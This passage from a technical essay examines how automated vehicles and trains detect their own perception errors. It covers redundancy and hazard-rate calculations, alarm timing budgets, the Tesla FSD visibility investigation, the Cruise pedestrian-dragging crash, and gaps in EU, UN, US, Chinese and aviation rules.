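They also assume that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day. One module would then fail about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not match its own formula.) Either figure is far above the limit, so the design uses three modules and brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear:

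hazard rate = (2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

The calculated performance of the six channels together is almost 300 times better than required, although each channel misses one obstacle in 25. The calculation in effect multiplies the six miss rates, which assumes that the channels fail independently, but all six use cameras and may therefore miss the same obstacles.

Some correlation within a module is acceptable. If r is 0.1 between the two channels, a module misses 0.54% of obstacles, and the hazard rate rises to 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is still within the limit. Correlation between the modules is much more damaging. If all three modules share 1% of one module's misses, the hazard rate is at least 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 13 times the limit. Even a share of 0.5%, at the low end of the usual range for β, would exceed the limit. To stay within it, the modules may share no more than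 about one miss in 1,300.

Gleirscher and colleagues recognise weather as a common cause of failure across channels. They expect dense fog or snow to produce images without recognisable shapes. At least one channel should detect this, and the train would then make an emergency stop. Lighter fog is a harder case because it could hide a distant obstacle while leaving the nearby track visible.

They propose a statistical test for other shared causes. Software identifies the pixels that led each channel to its result, and a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, developers retrain the network or change its structure. This could reveal that two channels rely on the same features, but channels that use different pixels can still miss the same obstacle. Comparing the channels' errors would be more convincing. Gottschalk and colleagues did this with their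 pairs of networks, and the chi-squared test rejected independence every time.

Such a comparison is feasible within one module. In 10,000 independent obstacle scenes, two channels that each miss 4% of obstacles should both miss about 16 if their misses are independent and about 54 if the correlation is 0.1. A few thousand scenes would be enough to distinguish these cases fairly well. The same method does not work for three modules, because independence predicts one joint miss in about 240 million scenes. Developers could instead test directly whether the three modules together meet the hazard limit, but this would require about 2.5 million independent obstacle scenes without a joint miss. One train encountering two such scenes a day would need more than 3,400 years to collect that many.

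The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If each channel reported a non-existent obstacle once every 1,000 kilometres, independently of the others, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 170 kilometres.

Certification is another obstacle. Under the European railway standard EN 50129, redundancy counts only as protection against random hardware faults, so developers get no credit for a second channel that catches a network's errors. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore propose using UL 4600, which lets developers include those errors in their safety case.

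## From alarm to safe stop

Whether a second sensor or a plan checker raises the alarm, the vehicle has to act on it in time. A monitor that flags a missed pedestrian only at the moment of impact has detected the error correctly, but too late to prevent the collision.

### The time budget

In ISO 26262, two shorter intervals have to fit inside the fault-tolerant time interval, the time from a fault to the hazard it can cause:

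detection time + reaction time ≤ fault-tolerant time interval

Detection time runs from the fault to the alarm, and reaction time runs from the alarm to the safe state. According to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), the standard directs engineers to divide the fault tolerant time interval but gives very little guidance on how.

Even the length of the interval is debatable. The shuttle in the earlier example, travelling at a constant 30 km/h, would reach the pedestrian 15 metres ahead in 1.8 seconds. Braking to a standstill takes 2.1 seconds, so a budget that had to fit all the braking into those 1.8 seconds could never work. The more useful deadline is the 0.76 seconds left before the shuttle must start braking. In *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024) object that engineers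 rely on subjective judgement to decide when a hazardous event begins. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on distance, relative speed, visibility and other factors, and a threshold at which the event begins. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but others can see and dispute the choice.

Suppose the shuttle's monitor checks ten pictures a second and raises an alarm after five suspicious ones in a row. That takes half a second, in which the shuttle travels 4.2 metres. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 7 metres. To stop in time, the shuttle then has 0.26 seconds to choose a response and build up brake pressure. If this takes 0.3 seconds, it hits the pedestrian at about 6 km/h. If the monitor also waits for ten suspicious pictures instead of five, the impact speed is about 22 km/h.

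When a bit flips, engineers count the time allowed for a safe stop from the flip. When a detector misses someone because of her coat, nothing has broken, so they need another starting point. Cheng and colleagues count from the moment the network begins to miss the object. For a fog bank, the count could start when the fog first comes into view, which would give the monitor more time.

### Fewer false alarms, later alarms

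At ten pictures a second, a false alarm in one of every 10,000 pictures means 3.6 false alarms an hour, or about 43 in a twelve-hour day. Waiting for several suspicious pictures before reacting removes many of these false alarms, but fewer if they persist from one picture to the next. For example, a reflection in a shop window may look suspicious for a whole second, or ten pictures.

The table compares three rules. The third column assumes that false alarms in successive pictures are independent. The fourth assumes that each one has a 50% chance of continuing into the next picture, and an unbroken run counts as one alarm. The last column assumes that the monitor flags a real error in 90% of pictures, independently each time.

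| Alarm rule | Earliest alarm | False alarms, independent | False alarms, persistent | Real errors caught within 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suspicious picture | 0.1 s | 3.6 an hour | 1.8 an hour | over 99.9% |
| Three of the last five | 0.3 s | almost never | one every 2.2 hours | 99% |
| Five in a row | 0.5 s | almost never | one every 9 hours | 59% |

Three out of five looks like a reasonable compromise, although a false alarm every two hours would be too many if each one stopped the shuttle. The last column is optimistic because a monitor that misses a problem in one picture tends to miss it in the next, and no filter can make up for alarms the monitor never raises.

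Unnecessary braking is not always a serious hazard. In July 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). But those cars had drivers who could override the braking. A driverless shuttle that stops for a reflection may stay there until its software or a remote operator lets it continue.

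### Slowing down, handing over, pulling over and stopping

A graded response lets the shuttle act on weak evidence without stopping every time. It needs 3.9 metres to stop from 20 km/h, compared with 8.7 metres from 30 km/h. With a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, the lower speed gives it 2.0 seconds before it must brake, rather than 0.76. The shuttle could therefore slow down after one suspicious picture near a busy crossing and wait for more evidence before stopping. Passengers would probably tolerate a few brief slowdowns an hour.

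Handing over control requires a driver who is paying attention and has time to understand the problem. Some new vehicles are designed without this option. Tesla's Cybercab, which began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

Pulling over gets the vehicle out of traffic, but it means driving on for several seconds, possibly with the same perception system that caused the alarm. Stopping in the lane relies less on perception but can be dangerous on a level crossing, in front of a fast vehicle or in the path of a fire engine. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) recalls that Cruise's robotaxis had repeatedly obstructed traffic and emergency responders in San Francisco. He also cautions that a "minimal risk condition" need not carry the lowest possible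 risk, despite its name.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver remains responsible. It relies only on cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began to abandon radar in mid-2021, it introduced a software monitor that detects when camera visibility becomes inadequate and warns the driver. The warning is meant to prompt a handover.

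NHTSA began investigating the monitor in October 2024 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, on 18 March 2026. NHTSA (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and estimates that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles. The case was apparently still open on 5 December 2026, when *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) described it as under way. That article is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence.

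NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed other crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The drivers were then the only remaining safeguard, and they had received either no warning or one that came too late for them to respond.

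Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling led to under-reporting. Even with complete reporting, the monitor's error coverage could not be calculated from crashes alone, because they leave out every drive on which the warning worked and every missed warning that did not end in a crash.

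In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for data that would help with such a calculation (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Tesla must provide counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed detections for two versions of the monitor. It must also divide the response into intervals much like those in the ISO 26262 budget, including how long the system takes to recognize an obscured view after it first appears, and how long it takes to disengage after an alert.

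NHTSA also wants to know what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the monitor miss more real problems. Another request concerns the "FSD Degraded" alert, which Tesla changed from red to yellow in 2024 while removing its chime. A less intrusive alert makes false alarms easier to tolerate, but a driver may take longer to notice it. The agency has not established that this change contributed to any crash, and it still calls the defect "alleged".

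### Why the Cruise robotaxi moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. Cruise commissioned reports from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, and Koopman combined their timelines:

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
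|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian point to a possible collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | It sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
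| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over |
| 8.8 | It comes to its final stop |

The car could have avoided the pedestrian completely by starting to brake when she entered its lane, but it took 0.53 seconds to send the braking command, about as long as the shuttle's monitor needs for five pictures. By then the software could no longer consistently classify her as a pedestrian, so it was reacting to an occupied space ahead.

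The second error came at impact. According to passages from the Exponent report in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn’t Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian* (2024), most of her body was hidden from the lidar sensors, which detected only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car, and the software classified the impact as a side collision.

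According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between staying put and pulling over based on the other road users involved, the point of impact and the apparent severity. It chose to pull over because it had classified the collision as a side impact. Koopman adds that a mapping error contributed to that decision.

The car dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h, and its programming would have allowed it to continue for up to 30 metres. It stopped early because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which a diagnostic attributed to a failed wheel speed sensor. The actual cause was her leg under the wheel. The hardware check therefore limited the harm even though its diagnosis was wrong. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. According to the report, as quoted by The Autopian, the software briefly detected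 her legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

The car detected an obstacle and a collision but lost track of the person and failed to locate her correctly. Its response also failed, because it moved one-twentieth of a second after stopping without establishing that the space underneath was clear. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so this was a functional insufficiency, and better diagnostic coverage of the processor would not have helped.

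Remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for their assessment, and suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to design the car to clear the road quickly. His case for waiting is strong, because a few more seconds in the lane would have delayed traffic, whereas moving worsened the pedestrian's injuries. He also recommends assuming that the commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

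Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that the updated version would have remained stationary. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At an average of 25 km/h, that is roughly 155 to 1,550 FIT. For comparison, the ASIL D limit is 10 FIT, although it covers random hardware failures and does not apply to this error.

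### Other cases from 2026

The recalls by Zoox, Waymo and Avride seem to involve different stages of the response. Zoox's problem with heavy smoke was in detection. Waymo's vehicles did slow down for standing water, so the more likely failure was in judging the danger or choosing a strong enough response. Avride's confident but inaccurate manoeuvres suggest a failure of judgement, and a monitor that relied on the system's own confidence would probably not have raised an alarm. The recall descriptions are too brief to confirm any of these diagnoses.

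Another possible case is the unproven allegation that Tesla's robotaxis have been speeding in active school zones. It comes from a petition that NHTSA began reviewing on 9 October 2026, which includes three links to videos as evidence. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes. If the allegation is correct, the vehicles may have missed the signs, or they may have read them but wrongly treated the lower limit as not in force. Telling these apart would require the vehicles' internal records as well as the videos.

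## What vehicle regulations require and what they leave unmeasured

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the conditions for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, including those that, like the shuttle, carry passengers along a fixed route. Annex II requires the system to "self-diagnose faults and failures" and to evaluate its ability to perform the entire driving task.

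The required response depends on the result. After a fault that does not significantly affect performance, the shuttle must respond safely, which can mean driving on. If it can no longer perform the driving task, it must slow down, at no more than 4 m/s² if possible, and stop in the safest available place. It must immediately signal major failures to its passengers and to its remote operator, if it has one.

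The regulation also prohibits the shuttle from resuming normal operation after a crash until a self-check or an operator has confirmed that it is in a safe state. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the shuttle may not drive off until either has confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

These checks do little about a detector's errors. Suppose the shuttle stops because its lidar found the woman in the padded coat and its camera did not. Once she has crossed, the two sensors agree again and every circuit passes its test, so the self-check would probably clear the shuttle to drive on, even though the detector would still miss the next person in a padded coat. The crash rule might not have kept the Cruise robotaxi stationary either. It blocks a return to normal operation, but a vehicle that moves off to pull over could count as still carrying out its minimal risk manoeuvre.

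Annex II does not specify what share of faults the system must find. An authority could refuse to approve a shuttle that found only half of them, but it would have no threshold to cite.

### When a missed pedestrian is not a fault

The regulation defines a fault much as ISO 26262 does, as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure. A flipped bit is clearly a fault, and the table with only 64 rows probably is too. It is doubtful that missing the padded coat counts as a fault, because the detector is in exactly the condition the authority approved.

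A neighbouring, broader clause requires the system to detect and respond to "malfunctioning behaviour", which includes behaviour the design did not intend. An authority could argue that this covers a detector that overlooks people, since nobody intended it to do so. But the regulation elsewhere lists false and missed detections as functional insufficiencies and assigns them to "operational safety", which concerns hazards "without system faults". The manufacturer must show that it gave operational safety acceptable consideration during development. Annex II does not explicitly require the vehicle to identify a missed detection on the road.

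The vehicle must detect when it leaves its operational design domain, based on conditions such as rain, snow, fog, light intensity, time of day and road markings. In effect, this requires monitoring some of the network's inputs. However, the manufacturer sets the domain's boundaries and is unlikely to include winter clothing among them.

The duty to evaluate the ability to drive has the most potential to require self-diagnosis. A shuttle could hardly meet it in full without estimating whether its detector is working in the current scene. But Annex II gives no method for this estimate and no standard for judging how good it is.

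### A limit for the vehicle but not for the monitor

The regulation sets numerical requirements for the vehicle as a whole. In towns, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. An authority can test this with a dummy, but the test will not reveal the shuttle's problem unless the dummy wears a padded coat.

Other numbers in the regulation limit how long a monitor may take. For people who suddenly enter the vehicle's path, the regulation assumes that the vehicle needs 0.1 seconds to start emergency braking. It requires the vehicle to avoid the collision only if the person was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. In the hardest case this requirement covers, a monitor that waits for five suspicious images at ten images a second would use 0.5 seconds of those 0.72.

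A footnote suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles driving twelve hours a day would reach ten million hours in about 2.3 years. The limit is indicative, and manufacturers may use another measure if they show that it leads to an acceptable risk.

A manufacturer could turn this limit into a target for its monitor. The detector in the earlier example makes ten hazardous misses in 360 operating hours, or 0.028 an hour. Suppose that one in 100 hazardous misses without an alarm kills someone, that a timely alarm always prevents the death, and that the whole limit is available for the detector's errors. The monitor may then overlook one miss in 100,000 hours:

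required error coverage = 1 − 0.00001/0.028 = 99.96%

If only one unflagged miss in 1,000 were fatal, the requirement would drop to 99.6%. This calculation would be consistent with the regulation, which requires the manufacturer to derive validation targets for the driving system from its acceptance criteria. But the regulation does not specifically require the manufacturer to extend the calculation to the monitor, and the share of misses that are fatal is hard to estimate.

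### The smallest object a parking system must see

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left Annex II unchanged. It added requirements for automated valet parking, in which a vehicle parks itself at up to 30 km/h. The European Commission intends these requirements to allow unlimited numbers of valet-parking vehicles. Driverless vehicles had previously relied on a scheme that limited each type to 1,500 registrations a year.

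The new annex comes closer than Annex II to measuring perception. The manufacturer must declare the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. Testers place this object around the parked vehicle, which must not start. They also place it at up to eight kinds of location along the vehicle's route, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and the vehicle must stop each time.

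Eight successes in eight independent trials would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system detects the object at least 69% of the time. The approval authority can ask for more tests and sets the criteria for passing. But size is the only property in the definition, and a person's clothing or posture can affect a trained detector just as much.

### The new United Nations rules

According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185 at its session of 22–26 June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement on 30 July. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it was not yet in force in early December.

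Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. Its counterpart, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in that agreement is expected to start incorporating all or part of a global regulation into its own law, or give notice of why it cannot.

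Both rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of vehicles in service. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group contrasts this approach with strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

Paragraph 6.1.4.2 of Regulation No. 185 deals with "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities", which sounds broad enough to include a missed pedestrian. A proposed explanation, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the three words as having no distinct meanings. Together they would cover any failure in the system's capability to drive within its operational design domain. The explanation then names three kinds of problem:

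- another vehicle system sends a warning signal
- a fault produces no warning signal, but a driver would notice it
- the driving system itself has a fault

The general wording could cover the padded-coat failure, since a shuttle that overlooks people in winter clothing is not fully capable of driving in winter. None of the three kinds clearly covers it. A driver would notice a flat tyre, for example, but only someone who knew what the detector had reported would notice that a pedestrian was missing from its list. The wording may still change. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the World Forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027.

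The manufacturer must also explain how its system handles failures. A June 2026 proposal to amend the global regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have the manufacturer describe responses such as fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems or removing some driving functions. Such a description does not show how often two redundant channels are wrong at the same time.

### Coverage of test scenarios

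Regulation No. 185 requires manufacturers to measure coverage, meaning the degree to which test scenarios include the situations the vehicle will face. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a post from a company that sells tools for this purpose, quotes a paragraph that calls for "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". This differs from diagnostic coverage and error coverage, so a shuttle could complete every scenario in a thorough test plan even if its monitor caught only a fifth of the detector's errors.

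Some of the scenarios must require the vehicle to start a fallback. A manufacturer could calculate the error coverage for those scenarios by counting how often the fallback began in time, but none of the paragraphs Foretellix quotes requires this calculation or sets a minimum for the result. The manufacturer chooses the metrics and targets, and the assessors judge whether they are reasonable.

In October 2026, the United Kingdom presented the drafting group with a list of inconsistencies in Regulation No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the list includes requirements that the regulation has no specific provision for assessing.

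### Reporting errors after they happen

The reporting duties cover a network's errors more clearly than the on-board fault diagnosis duty does. GlobalAutoRegs summarises three proposed clarifications of the guidance. The first would have manufacturers report lost redundancy, reduced driving capability and degraded computing. The second would add performance limitations that affect driving within the declared domain and create an unreasonable risk. The third would make repeated departures from the driving requirements reportable.

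If the shuttle regularly failed to brake for people in padded coats, its manufacturer would have to report the problem even though no part was faulty. But somebody has to discover the problem first, and if the shuttle fails to brake and nobody is hurt, there may be no evidence of the failure.

Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, wants crash reports to include whether a system failed, whether the vehicle started a fallback and whether it had left its operational design domain. It also wants the distance driven, because crash counts mean little without it. These data would show how often vehicles react to a problem and how many crashes occur without a reaction but, as in the Tesla investigation, they would not be enough to calculate error coverage.

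### Lane keeping, emergency braking and China's standard

UN Regulation No. 157 applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-like roads without the driver's attention. The text reproduced by Lexploria, a legal database, requires such a system to manage all situations, including failures, and to run self-checks to detect failures and to confirm its performance at all times. The regulation's example is a check that, since the vehicle started, the system has detected an object at least as far away as its declared detection range. That range must be at least 46 metres for a car limited to 60 km/h.

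This self-check is one of the few in vehicle law that test what a perception system can do. It could reveal a dirty or misaligned sensor. However, detecting one lorry at 46 metres is weak evidence that the system will detect a motorcycle at the same distance, and the check does not count the objects the system has missed.

The 2024 version of FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking, requires the braking system to continuously detect malfunctions, including reduced performance caused solely by a blocked sensor, and to light a warning lamp when it detects one. Mud on a lens therefore counts as a malfunction even if no component is broken. The clause would probably not cover a failure to recognize a person in an unfamiliar coat, because the coat doesn't block the sensor. In that version, NHTSA set a compliance date of September 2029 for most new light vehicles.

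| Rule | What the vehicle must detect | Requirements specific to learned components | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, Annex II | Faults, failures, malfunctioning behaviour and departures from the operational design domain | None | None for detection, but an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour for the vehicle |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Faults, malfunctions and abnormalities that affect the ability to drive | None so far | The manufacturer sets targets for test scenarios |
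| UN Regulation No. 157 | Failures and reduced performance | None | Detection range of at least 46 m at 60 km/h |
| FMVSS 127 (as issued in 2024) | Malfunctions, including those from blocked sensors | None | None for detection |

China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. The rules that GlobalAutoRegs summarises deal more with responding to failures than with detecting them. For example, if a fallback driver does not take over, the vehicle must be able to change lanes and should try to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The driver must restart the powertrain before using the system again. China's representative told the UN working party that the country had based its rules on the draft global regulation and added more detailed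 provisions.

### What an inspector can check

*Assuring Regulatory Compliance of Connected and Automated Vehicles During their Operational Lifetime* (IAMTS, 2023) warns that weaknesses inherent in automated systems must not undo the safety these systems promise. Vehicles change after approval, and in the EU, periodic inspection is meant to catch some of these changes. Under Regulation 2022/1426, an inspector must be able to see whether the failure lamp works and whether it indicates a failure. The inspector must also be able to check the system's functioning and software integrity through an electronic interface, where the vehicle's design allows it and the data are available.

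A document from the Council of the European Union (2026) lists more detailed inspection criteria. Inspectors would read trouble codes, confirm that the software version is valid, look for damaged or corroded parts and check that the vehicle is ready for inspection. An earlier Council version also describes tests in which the inspector activates a component to see whether it works.

All of this suits hardware and could reveal an outdated or altered network. The shuttle's detector would pass because it is the approved version with the approved weights. If its error rate has risen because clothing fashions have changed or the operator has added a street with different lighting, no trouble code will record it. An inspector could park the shuttle in front of a dummy, but as the valet-parking test suggests, a few successful detections would rule out only a very poor detector. Measuring a moderate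 decline would take hundreds of varied scenes, which are more practical to get from a simulator or fleet recordings than to stage in an inspection bay.

### Why regulators avoid technical limits

Regulators deliberately write rules that do not depend on one technology. UNECE (2024), the UN commission that hosts the World Forum, aims for "technologically neutral" provisions in its regulation on driver assistance. The draft global regulation on automated driving systems aims to foster innovation and keep road safety high, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It requires a safety case rather than a single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

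This caution is reasonable because a limit written for camera networks might not fit a model that turns sensor data directly into a path. A fixed coverage target would also give manufacturers an incentive to test in good weather, when the target is easier to meet.

These reasons count against naming a technology or imposing one universal percentage, but they are less convincing against requiring measurement, because error coverage can be measured however a monitor works. A regulator could ask every manufacturer for its monitor's error coverage and false-alarm rate, and for the scenes used to measure them, without prescribing any technology. Publishing the answers would at least show how the monitors differ.

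Consumer Reports criticises the draft global regulation for lacking objective criteria. The draft compares the driving system with a "competent and careful human driver", which the organisation considers a sound general idea but too vague to enforce by itself. It also warns that without independent review, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which only the manufacturer decides whether the vehicle is safe enough. In its December 2024 survey, 59% of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles, and another 20% supported it somewhat.

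The warning applies most directly to the United States, where no authority approves a vehicle before sale. Under the UN and EU rules, an authority or its technical service examines the safety case, so the manufacturer is not the only judge, but the evidence still comes mostly from the manufacturer. Under the EU regulation, authorities verify this evidence through targeted spot checks and tests, but a spot check is unlikely to find an error that occurs once in 100,000 hours.

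### The EU AI Act

Most duties for high-risk AI in the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, do not apply directly to vehicles that need type approval. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components.

One of those requirements is that providers declare a system's accuracy and the metrics they used. If the Commission carried this over into vehicle law, the shuttle's manufacturer might have to state how many pedestrians its detector finds. The share of the detector's errors that the shuttle's monitor catches would be a separate figure, which the Act does not explicitly require.

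### Proposals for learned components

The UN working party on automated vehicles has a group on artificial intelligence, whose document is due in June 2027. At the group's meeting in October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system for manufacturers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, manufacturers would have to use organisational processes to control their data, model development, testing, changes and in-service monitoring. The proposal expressly avoids setting test procedures for particular AI products or requiring new approvals for model updates.

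A management system could require a manufacturer to measure its monitor's error coverage after each change. But the exemption from new approvals is hard to reconcile with Terrosi and colleagues' experiment, in which further training improved a driving network but made its unchanged monitor less effective. If an update can have that effect, someone outside the company has reason to look at the new figures. Another paper on the use of AI in vehicle safety systems, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, is stricter and treats a retrained network as a new version that must be validated and assessed again before its release as a controlled software update.

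Japan has raised the subject of end-to-end systems, and sees advantages in their flexibility and lower dependence on detailed maps. It is concerned that people have little insight into the model's decisions, that behaviour can be hard to reproduce and that investigators may not find the cause of a crash. Japan proposes identifying the issues first, then discussing whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then drafting amendments. This order is sensible but slow. GlobalAutoRegs lists January 2028 and January 2029 as the dates for drafts in the next phase of work on the two UN regulations.

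The European Commission is working on indicators of safety in service, including crashes, near misses and risky behaviour. Researchers tested some of them on a US collection of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision with an AUROC of 0.832. Indicators like these could provide evidence of a problem before anyone is injured. However, if a vehicle calculates them from its own list of objects, it will not count a near miss with a pedestrian who is not on the list.

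In the United States, NHTSA opened a docket on 31 July 2026 to update its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. Possible chapters include safety cases, validation and continuous safety monitoring. Self-diagnosis could fit under several of them, but manufacturers would be free to ignore the updated guidance.

### How aviation approaches the problem

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more specific guidance on learned components than the road rules. Under its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, applicants should define an operational design domain for the learned component as well as for the larger system. During operation, the system should monitor whether the component's inputs stay within that domain, in both range and distribution. It should also monitor the outputs and alert the user to deviations.

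For the shuttle, this would require the manufacturer to describe the pictures for which the detector's performance holds, and to build a monitor that recognises pictures outside that description. A description based on pictures from May to September would at least lead people to ask how the detector performs in January. But the monitor could still perform poorly, because EASA's paper sets no minimum for error coverage and no limit on false alarms. Dario and colleagues' monitors for runway detection include checks of this kind, yet they were only somewhat better than rejecting pictures at random.

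The paper also covers only systems that assist or work with a human, so a pilot can still notice a wrong runway. The shuttle has no one to do this. For large aeroplanes, the established rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers struggle to assign part of that limit to a network, as they do for cars.

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International set out to close part of this gap with ED-324/ARP6983, a joint process standard for developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning. Like the software part of ISO 26262, it relies on the quality of the development process and leaves it to the applicant to show how many of the network's errors a monitor catches in flight.
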